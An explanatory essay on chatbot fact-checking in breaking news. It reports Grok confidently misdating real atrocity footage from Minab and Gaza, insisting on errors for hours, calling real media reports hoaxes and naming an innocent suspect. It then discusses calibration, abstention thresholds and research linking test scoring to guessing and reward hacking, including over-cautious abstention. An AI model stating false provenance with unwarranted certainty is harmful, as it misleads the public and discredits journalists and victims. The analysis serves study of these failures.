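One user asked Grok exactly when and where the Minab footage was filmed. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) collected Grok's replies about the video for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Grok told some users that the video showed the aftermath of a Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, on 16 December 2014. It told others that the clip came from Kabul in May 2021, after an attack on a girls' school there. It told still others, correctly, that the footage was from Minab and that it "matches 100% with today's event". Grok gave all three answers within about a day, and they sounded equally certain.

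When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the clip. A user pointed this out, and Grok replied, "Crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car—all match exactly." The list suggests that the error came from the way models process images. A model converts a picture into numbers that represent its content, then produces words that fit those numbers and the question. The result works much like a description, and the model looks for a known event that fits it.

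Such a description fits far too many events. Suppose nine in ten videos of a wrecked school show a crowd, smoke and debris. These features are then equally likely to appear in a clip from Minab or one from Peshawar, so finding them doesn't change the odds between the two. A combination of trees, kerb and roofline that occurs at one site in 100,000 would multiply the odds in favour of a matching site by about 100,000. All five of Grok's matches were things that turn up after almost any attack on a city building.

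When several events fit an image, Grok is much more likely to name a famous old one. Its training text must contain a great deal about Peshawar and Kabul, but nothing about that morning's strike. Retrieval may not correct this, because a text search for a school attack with smoke and crowds will also return the old attacks, and can return other users' false claims. RTÉ cites the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, which reported that misinformation already on X appeared to have shaped the Kabul answer.

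This also explains why the wrong answers are so precise. Once the model has wrongly matched an image to the Peshawar attack, it can supply that attack's actual date and death toll, and the names of broadcasters that covered it. A user who asks for a time and place will also usually get them. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* cites Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, as saying that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question.

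When RTÉ asked Grok how it verifies images, it replied that it "relies on pattern recognition from training data, cross-references, and artifact spotting". This fits the explanation above, but a chatbot's description of how it works is weak evidence.

The wrong answers had consequences for the news organisations that had shown the footage. Grok described a video from the Spanish agency EFE as an old clip from Kabul, and the correction never spread as far as the error, according to a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026). When EFE's staff committee complained, users answered with insults. Other users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake image. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes an RTVE journalist as saying that Grok "insisted on its mistake" for hours and called the media reports a hoax. In Germany, the fact-checking newsroom Correctiv (2026) rebutted a claim that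 the broadcaster ZDF had shown footage from Peshawar.

### Other real pictures that Grok called old

Within days Grok was also giving the wrong location for aerial photographs of the graves, which showed rows of freshly dug plots. When users asked about the photographs, Grok placed them in Jakarta, Indonesia, according to ASL19. It gave other users a different explanation. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, used a reverse image search to trace one of the photographs to Iran's foreign minister and to Reuters, which had published it on 2 March. It then matched the graves' location to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. Human Rights Watch found satellite images showing ground preparation beginning on the afternoon of 1 March, and counted at least 100 new grave sites in aerial pictures published the next day.

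Some questions about these pictures were fair. Human Rights Watch could not establish that every grave was for a victim of the school strike. Eikdar (2026), in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, judged that the images released on 3 March did not look AI-generated but showed far fewer than a hundred graves. Neither point supports the claim that the pictures were taken in Jakarta. An Indian lawyer with a large following nevertheless posted that one of them showed "Indonesia during Covid", and more than 600,000 people viewed the post. It is unclear whether the lawyer got the idea from Grok.

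Grok had made the same kind of mistake about Gaza the previous summer. On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP) photographed a girl in a crowd begging for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. A user asked Grok whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account that had posted it was propagandist. Grok agreed that the picture was from 2014 and identified the girl as a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority in Iraq, fleeing the Islamic State group. That user had mentioned the year, but others who asked only what the picture showed got much the same answer. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, and DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) reproduce answers that variously date the picture to 10, 11 and 13 August 2014.

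DW traced the photograph to a set of 11 in AP's archive. The metadata there records the time and place, and another frame shows the girl from a different angle. Dirga also looked for the supposed original. Reuters photographers took pictures of Yazidi refugees in August 2014, but none matches the Gaza photograph. One does show a girl of similar age and features, a resemblance that a description would capture. Grok corrected itself on 28 July and repeated the error the next day.

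At about the same time, US Senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a malnourished child in Gaza with his mother. A user asked Grok what year the images were from, and it answered that they showed children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. According to AP's records, the pictures show two-year-old Yazan and his mother, Naima Abu Ful, at home in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025. DW found that some users repeated Grok's answer under the senator's post, and others used Grok's errors to claim that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

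The third Gaza photograph, taken by Omar al-Qattaa for the news agency AFP on 2 August 2025, shows Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that when users asked where the picture came from, Grok stated with certainty that it was taken in Yemen nearly seven years earlier. Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok under fire for Gaza child image error* adds that Grok named the child as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni. AFP had its own photographer's word and an interview with Mariam's mother, who said the girl's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. By the time AFP reported this, users had accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation because he had shared the authentic picture.

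Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested to Dirga that Grok's standing instructions might partly explain the mistake, since they told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That may have made Grok slower to accept AP's account. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because another company's chatbot had made almost the same mistake in June.

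On 9 June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them during protests. A user asked Grok where one of the pictures came from, and Grok said they "likely originated from Afghanistan in 2021", during the American evacuation. When another user objected that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained them, Grok changed the location to "probably the U.S. Capitol", still in 2021, according to a WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. Grok told someone else that the photographs were real and cited the Chronicle, as Daily Dot reported. ChatGPT wrongly traced one photograph to a US military website in August 2021, according to Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025).

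Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, confirmed for PolitiFact that the Chronicle had published both photographs that same day. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no copies online from before 9 June. The evidence for the location is weaker than in the Minab case, because the pictures show bare interiors, the Chronicle did not name the photographer, and the case for Los Angeles rests mainly on the newspaper's reputation. But there was no evidence for Afghanistan. One post that spread the false claim and accused Democrats of lying drew 341,000 views in two days.

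### False pictures that Grok called real

Grok made the opposite kind of mistake with a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station, which it described as a blaze in Tel Aviv. The video was genuine, but its caption was false. A user had asked only what Grok thought of it, and Grok called the scene "consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris impacts", a description that would fit almost any burning building. Grok later said the fire was at a residential building in Tel Aviv in 2024, which was also wrong. Searching for an older copy of the video might not have helped, because the station had burned that same day. Comparing the building with the one in Tel Aviv, or noticing that a large fire was in the news in Scotland, could have exposed the error. X was already showing some users a note that the fire was not in Tel Aviv.

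AI-made footage causes the same error for a different reason, since there is no original event to find. ASL19 describes a widely shared video in which missiles fall on Israel in a uniform pattern like rain and hit without a sound, both signs of AI generation. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes and gave it a date when asked in English, but when asked in Arabic it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. DFRLab found that when Grok was asked about the AI-made airport video of June 2025, it reported captions reading "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" that were not in the picture.

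Faked speech is harder for an ordinary viewer to detect. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a circulating video appeared to show the Pakistani military's chief spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Grok told a user, "There is no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated." Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed to BOOM that it was a deepfake, or footage fabricated by software. As with the Bondi clip, finding no evidence proved little, but a reader would take Grok's answer to mean that the video was real.

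### Which error does more harm

These cases can't show which error is more common, because journalists choose the ones that matter. Calling a real picture fake probably does more damage when the picture documents an atrocity, partly because such evidence is scarce. Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or bereaved families in Minab, so it relied heavily on satellite images and on 18 videos and photographs from the scene and the funerals. People who have dismissed those pictures have little other evidence of what happened.

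A false denial of a picture also tends to become a denial of the event. Grok misdated the Minab clip and also wrote, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school." Such denials cast suspicion on whoever showed the picture, as EFE and Caron found. By contrast, when Grok accepts a fake, the fake often depicts something that did happen. Iranian missiles were hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026, so a reader fooled by the footage was wrong about the clip and perhaps about the scale of the damage.

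That comparison has limits, because a false admission of military losses during a conflict between two nuclear powers could do more harm than a misdated photograph. Fakes also help people who want to deny real events. Full Fact found that a picture shared by a British MP, showing parents leaning over body bags after the Minab strike, was fake. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated image of a blood-spattered schoolbag, according to the EBU. A reply bot that confirms such pictures gives deniers an error to cite later, and one that rejects them without adding that the strike took place directly encourages denial.

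Developers can't solve the problem by making the bot more suspicious. With the same evidence, a more suspicious model will accept fewer fakes but also reject more genuine pictures. In the published instructions for the reply bot, its developers did tell it to be extremely sceptical. Suspicion was reasonable in March 2026, when Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos. But the prevalence of fakes is only a reason to doubt a clip, not evidence that it shows Peshawar on a particular day in 2014.

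### What software can add in late 2026

Language models can already help with some of this work. In the Java case, in September 2025, Full Fact gave ChatGPT stills from a related video and the name of the school, and it returned coordinates that led to a match on Street View. It could not work out where the original clip was filmed, because the clip showed too little. Newer models can probably do more. This worked because a person checked every suggestion, so a wrong guess wasted only a few minutes. A reply bot posts its guess publicly as the answer, without that check.

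Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot only about what is visible, such as signs, uniforms and landmarks, or which parts are too blurred to identify. The chatbot's answers still need checking. ASL19 found an image of a missile bearing the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims", which Grok read as "Death to Israel".

Watermarks can identify some fakes more reliably. Google's image and video generators add SynthID, an invisible pattern that Google's software can detect. PolitiFact explained during the Iran war that anyone can upload a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether it contains the mark. Google's detector identified the schoolbag image this way. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because another company's generator may have made the picture. General AI detectors such as Hive detect statistical traces instead. Hive gave only a 0.1% chance that either of Newsom's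 photographs was AI-generated. This countered the claim that they were AI fakes, but it didn't show where they were taken, since a genuine photograph from Afghanistan could have scored just as low.

Another approach is to prove where a genuine picture came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to a file, listing the device or program that made it and any later edits. If someone alters the record or the picture, the signature no longer matches. Only some cameras, phones and editing programs add these records, and a screenshot or an upload can remove them, so a missing record does not make a picture suspect.

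Satellite images settled the Minab case, but they now need checking too. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) described manipulated and AI-generated aerial views circulating during the war, so a verifier should get the image from the satellite company rather than from a post. A signed record of when and where the Glasgow video was filmed could have exposed it immediately, but someone who wants to pass it off as footage of Tel Aviv can remove the record by filming the screen.

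## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a verdict

Once a reply bot has searched for reports and looked at the picture, it has to reach a verdict based on what it found. This is harder when users ask "is this true?" under a post that contains several claims, because "this" could mean the caption, the picture, a quotation, or an accusation that the post only implies.

### One post, four claims

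An invented post reads, "Eastgate Bridge has just collapsed. The mayor was asked about it last month and said, 'It will hold.'" The attached video shows a bridge falling into a river. A bot that checks the post an hour later might find no news reports of a collapse, so the main claim is unverified. It might find the same video on a page from two years ago, so the claim that the clip shows today's collapse is false. It might also find a council recording in which the mayor says "it will hold" about the city's budget. The quotation would be rated mixed, because the words are genuine but the subject is wrong. The post also implies that the mayor ignored a known danger, but its only support for this is the quotation, so the accusation is unverified too.

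A one-word reply can't cover all of this. "False" would be right about the video, but someone about to drive across the bridge could take it to mean the bridge is safe. With "Mixed", the reader wouldn't know which part was wrong.

Treating the post as one claim also makes a verdict of "true" harder to justify. If a post has three independent parts and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A bot that judges each part separately can still report 90% confidence in the part the user cares about.

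Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers often use AVeriTeC, a test set of real-world claims with four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) uses the same four labels for claims that combine a picture with text. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) points out that missing evidence and conflicting evidence need different remedies. Another search may help when evidence is missing, but not when the model already has good evidence on both sides.

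One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three language models read both parts and answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. They could have split the claim by type of wearer and refuted it for healthy people without denying the risk to the patients.

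### When silence counts as evidence

A bot is most likely to confuse "unverified" with "false" when its search finds nothing. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by language models, allows the model that checks the articles to call a claim refuted only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. Without this rule, a checker tends to treat claims that the evidence never mentions as refuted.

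The rule makes sense for a fixed bundle of documents, which may have had no reason to mention the claim, but it is too strict for breaking news. Newsrooms have every reason to report a fallen bridge, so the longer they publish nothing about one, the more their silence counts against the claim.

Suppose the bridge claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. That is reasonable for questioned posts in general, since Grok's true and false verdicts split almost evenly in Wack and Warren's sample, though a bridge collapse is an unusual claim. Suppose also that if the bridge had fallen, there would be a 70% chance that no news outlet had reported it after one hour, because reporters need time to confirm it. If it hadn't fallen, that chance would be 98%, which allows for an occasional outlet repeating the rumour. If no outlet has reported the collapse after an hour, the probability that the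 claim is true is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98), or about 42%.

An hour of silence barely changes the estimate. If the collapse were real, the outlets would still be silent after twelve hours perhaps 5% of the time, and the same calculation then puts the probability of a collapse at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.98), or about 5%. The twelve-hour figure replaces the one-hour figure, and the two shouldn't be multiplied, because the twelve hours include the first one.

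These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If the post comes from an account that has made up disasters before, the claim's probability might start at 10%, and an hour without news reports would lower it to 7%. If the bridge is in a remote valley, or in a country where the internet is down, as it largely was in Iran on the day of the Minab strike, outlets may take much longer to report a real collapse.

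The bot's search can also miss reports that exist. If it misses them half the time, the chance of finding nothing about a real collapse after twelve hours rises from 5% to 52.5%, and the claim is still about 35% likely after an empty search. A bot that can't open the main local news sites should therefore treat an empty search as much weaker evidence against a claim.

### What a wrong verdict costs

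The bot still needs a rule for turning a probability into a verdict, and the rule should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Xu traces this idea to a 1957 paper on character recognition, in which Chow worked out when a machine should decline to name a character.

Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 10 points, "unverified" a penalty of 2, and a correct verdict none. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the average penalty is 10 × (1 − p) for answering "true" and 10 × p for answering "false". "True" has a lower average penalty than "unverified" only when p is above 80%, and "false" does only when p is below 20%.

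At one hour, with p at 42%, the average penalty is 5.8 for "true", 4.2 for "false" and 2 for "unverified", so the bot should abstain. At twelve hours, with p at 5%, the average penalty for "false" is only 0.5, so the bot should answer "false" after the same empty search. The average penalty for the better guess is highest when p is 50%, where it reaches 5, so the bot should never answer "unverified" if the penalty for that is more than 5.

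Other claims need other costs. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Claim | Cost of a wrong "true" | Cost of a wrong "false" | Cost of "unverified" | Answer "true" above | Answer "false" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge has collapsed | 10 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| A named person committed a crime | 50 | 10 | 2 | 96% | 20% |
| Residents must evacuate now | 10 | 100 | 2 | 80% | 2% |

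If a bot wrongly confirms an accusation, people may threaten the innocent person accused, and a later correction may not stop them. Grok created that risk when it named a retired banker as the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting. Given the possible harm, even 90% confidence would not have been enough to name him.

Wrongly calling an evacuation warning false is worse than wrongly calling it true, because the first mistake may keep a family in the path of a fire, while the second sends them on an unnecessary drive. A chatbot can dismiss a report about a bridge if it has only a 5% chance of being true, but that chance is too high to dismiss an evacuation order.

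A fixed penalty for answering "unverified" works badly for warnings, because the reader still has to decide what to do. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed penalty for declining assumes a constant loss from whoever decides next. If "unverified" instead carries a penalty of 20 when the warning is real, because people wait, and 1 when it isn't, "true" has the lower expected penalty once the probability that the warning is real reaches 31%. But a bot shouldn't call a claim true when it estimates that the claim is probably false. It would do better to answer "unverified" and send the user straight to the emergency services' official channel.

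### Calibration and the Brier score

These thresholds work only if the bot is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such a bot gives 80% to a large number of claims, about 80% of them will be true.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such probabilities. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared difference between the probability the bot gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

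Suppose a bot gives ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If nine are true, it has nine squared errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81, for an average of 0.09. If only six are true, the average rises to 0.33. A bot that had given all ten claims 50% would have scored 0.25, so the overconfident bot did worse than one with no information. A bot that had given each claim 60% would have scored 0.24.

Overconfidence also makes a bot answer when the abstention rule should have stopped it. If only 60% of the claims it rates 90% likely are true, it will estimate an average penalty of 1 for a "true" verdict when the actual average is 4. Good calibration alone doesn't make a bot useful, though. If half of all claims are true, a bot that gives every claim a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers tell true claims from false ones.

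### Why models guess

Developers judge models largely by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is why hallucinations (plausible but false statements) survive the later stages of training. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

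"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer given with confidence p then earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is more than zero only if p is above t. With a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4 points. The bridge rule has the same 4-to-1 ratio, because a wrong verdict is 8 worse than "unverified" and a correct one is 2 better.

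OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, but with the bridge example's penalties, its total over 100 questions would be 752, compared with 364 for the newer model.

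The argument makes sense, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. A model may also guess because it can't tell what it doesn't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both ability and incentive as causes but don't test them separately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that incentives matter. The researchers rewarded models during training for answering "I don't know", and moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

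Some tests now penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, scores models from −100 to 100. In its April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. That rate is how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. So xAI had a model that guessed relatively little when recalling facts, although this is weak evidence of how its reply bot handles an hour-old post.

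### How search affects a model's caution

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing convincing. Later studies suggest that search can make some models less cautious.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, with and without search. Half of the questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 5.9.

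The search results made a much bigger difference. When all the relevant pages seemed to support some answer, the six models in this comparison correctly abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Such pages made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches found, because people mostly write about what they know.

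This is a particular problem in breaking news, when hundreds of people may post that the bridge has fallen but hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that nobody knows yet. A live page from the police or a local newsroom that lists unconfirmed claims could give a bot a reason to abstain, if the search finds it. When Xie and colleagues added artificial documents of this kind to their collection, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the documents ranked too low in the results.

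Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told six models that abstaining was a valid response, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. A reply bot's operator could try the same change without retraining the model.

Search may also make a model more confident in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without search, with search, and after further training in how to search. On the questions in one set that the model got wrong all three times, its average confidence was 88% without search, 90% with search, and 95% after the training. Its overall accuracy also rose, from 15.5% to 43.1%, so search made the model more useful, but its confidence became a worse guide to when it was wrong.

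Xuan and colleagues blame noisy search results. On mathematics problems, where the model could run code and see the result, its confidence in wrong answers fell. They also reduced calibration error by up to 68% by training models with a reward for good calibration, based in one version on the Brier score. These were small models, so either effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial bot. The effect of search may also depend on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of models that make forecasts, found that search helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology.

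A model may recognise that the evidence conflicts and still give a one-sided verdict. Xu gave four models 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as having conflicting evidence. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, but the models still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. When Xu asked them separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Xu did not independently confirm the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. But it seems worth having a bot assess the evidence and choose a verdict in separate steps.

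Systems designed for fact-checking have struggled with these verdicts too. In the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, according to Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*

### The case against frequent abstention

A bot can also abstain too often. If it answers every question with "unverified", the rumour stays in the thread unanswered, and the user is no better able to decide whether to share it. Under the penalties in the bridge example, this bot would incur a total penalty of 200 for every 100 claims. A bot that always gave a true or false verdict would do better if it was right more than 80% of the time.

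Many abstentions are also mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking system built on a small open model, using evidence that was easy to find. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model was given complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It reached verdicts on the other 18, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned them.

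One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence that contradicted this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict didn't match the reasoning, the rules changed it to "not enough information", although it could have been sent back for correction. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

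Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a GPT-5.4 agent that could answer "uncertain". The agent checked 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and common misconceptions. It answered 93.7% of them, abstaining on six, and 97.8% of its answers were correct. Yang presents this as a good trade-off between coverage and reliability.

But the same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and got 97.9% right. Each system made two mistakes, and the cautious one also left six claims unanswered. Under the penalties in the bridge example, the cautious system would have a total penalty of 32 and the other 20. Most of these claims were probably much easier to settle than an hour-old rumour, so the result is a reason not to abstain when good evidence exists, but it doesn't count against abstaining early in a crisis.

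Chatbots can often give a correct verdict. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that when NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them. Calling all of those stories "unverified" would have lost many correct answers.

Chatbots disagreed about an altered photograph from President Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said the evidence was insufficient. Copilot's answer was better than Grok's but less useful than the correct answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

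Grok seldom declines outright to give a verdict. Of the 24,439 posts in Wack and Warren's sample for which they had an answer, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. They counted non-committal answers as mixed, so the true abstention rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 22%.

Some of those mixed verdicts were probably too cautious. Wack and Warren gave 200 of them to a Perplexity search model, which reached a clear answer on 167 and judged 100 of those claims accurate. The Perplexity model may have had later reporting, so the evidence could have been much weaker when Grok replied. The sample also doesn't separate posts about events an hour old from the rest, so it can't show whether Grok abstains more often when it has the least evidence.

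## Saying how sure the answer is, in public

A bot that judges a claim "unverified" still has to decide how to say so. In a private chat, the user can ask what a vague answer means. A public reply also has to make sense to people who didn't ask the question and who may see only part of the answer or read it a day later.

### How a public reply travels

Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies in the spring of 2025 typically reached small audiences and rarely got beyond the person who had asked. But people have a reason to share a reply when it helps them in an argument. Users shared Grok's wrong answers about the wounded Bondi survivor and Bernie Sanders's Gaza photographs to support their arguments.

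Someone who wants to use a chatbot's reply to win an argument also has a reason to crop it. If the chatbot writes "There is no evidence of a collapse" and adds two sentences later that it is too early to tell, a screenshot of the opening makes an open question look like a denial. The safest protection is to put the doubt in the same sentence as the claim, so that it is hard to quote one without the other.

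Replies also go out of date. "No reports so far" may be accurate at 9 am and wrong by 9.20, but the reply stays under the post, and someone who opens the thread that evening may take it as current.

In most of the hedging experiments described below, one person reads a complete answer in private. The results are better evidence of how people read a hedge than of what happens to it in a thread.

### Four things a hedge can mean

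A phrase such as "this can't be confirmed" can describe four quite different situations:

- Nobody knows yet. The police are still on their way to the bridge.
- The bot didn't find the answer. The local newspaper has the story, but its site blocks the bot.
- Sources disagree. The city says the bridge is open, and a bus company says it is closed.
- The bot is poor at this kind of task, such as dating a video from a few still frames.

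Readers need to know which of these applies because it affects what they should do next. If nobody knows, they can only wait. If the search found nothing, they can try the local newspaper themselves. If sources disagree, it helps to know who those sources are and which of them has somebody at the bridge. If the bot is bad at working out when videos were filmed, asking it again tomorrow is pointless, but a reverse image search might work.

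Grok's replies have often left these meanings unclear. When it reported finding nothing on either the genuine Bondi video or the faked one of a Pakistani military spokesman, readers couldn't tell whether its search had failed or it was bad at judging video.

Software could separate some of these cases. A record of the search shows whether any retrieved pages addressed the claim and whether they conflict. Developers can measure in advance how often a model misdates videos. "Nobody knows yet" is harder to justify, because an empty search can't establish it. The bot needs a source for that statement, such as a police statement that officers have not confirmed the report. Without one, it should write only that it found nothing and where it looked.

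Grok seldom gives readers enough information to judge for themselves how certain an answer is. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, it named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. It referred to unnamed reports or searches in another 59.8%, and gave a verdict with no evidence in the remaining 9.8%.

Wording can't help if the model doesn't detect when it should be unsure. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed people using an AI tool to check claims in data-driven articles. Only one of the tool's 79 verdicts was "unverifiable", and it wasn't for the claim the researchers had classed that way.

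### The headline experiment

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS, is the best-known warning about hedges. The same team later tested language models on PolitiFact's claims. The figures below come from the study's 2023 preprint, *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*, and may differ slightly from the published ones.

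The researchers showed 1,548 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each set of participants, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw a ChatGPT fact-check under each one, and a third could click a button to see the fact-check.

ChatGPT was good at rejecting false headlines and poor at confirming true ones:

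| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Overall, the fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. But they did harm in two situations. Among people who had to see the checks, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the group without checks. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9.12 points higher. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on two headlines and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.69 to 16.35 points.

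Readers may have had some reason to find a false headline more believable when ChatGPT said it was unsure. Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true. Anyone who noticed how readily it called other headlines false could reasonably have taken "unsure" as a good sign. The experiment can't show whether people reasoned this way.

Grok's mixed verdicts may send a weaker version of the same signal, since the Perplexity model that rechecked some of them rated most of the claims it could settle as accurate. What a hedge means therefore depends partly on how the bot uses its other verdicts. If it labels most false claims false and hedges on the true ones, regular readers will learn to read "unverified" as "probably true", even if the operator doesn't intend that.

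People who could choose whether to see a check were about 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they opened the check than when they didn't. They may have opened the checks for headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the checks misled them. People who tag a reply bot also choose which posts to ask about, so the same problem affects any comparison between those who ask and those who don't.

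Matthew DeVerna, the lead author, told PsyPost that the study used an already outdated version of ChatGPT and showed each participant a single response. Newer models would presumably confirm more of the true headlines, but in the first hour after an event, even a good model may have to be unsure about most claims.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the wording of hedges. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some of them, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for others the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

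| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges improved accuracy significantly, but the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. Replies on X often use impersonal phrases such as "reports remain unconfirmed", which may help less.

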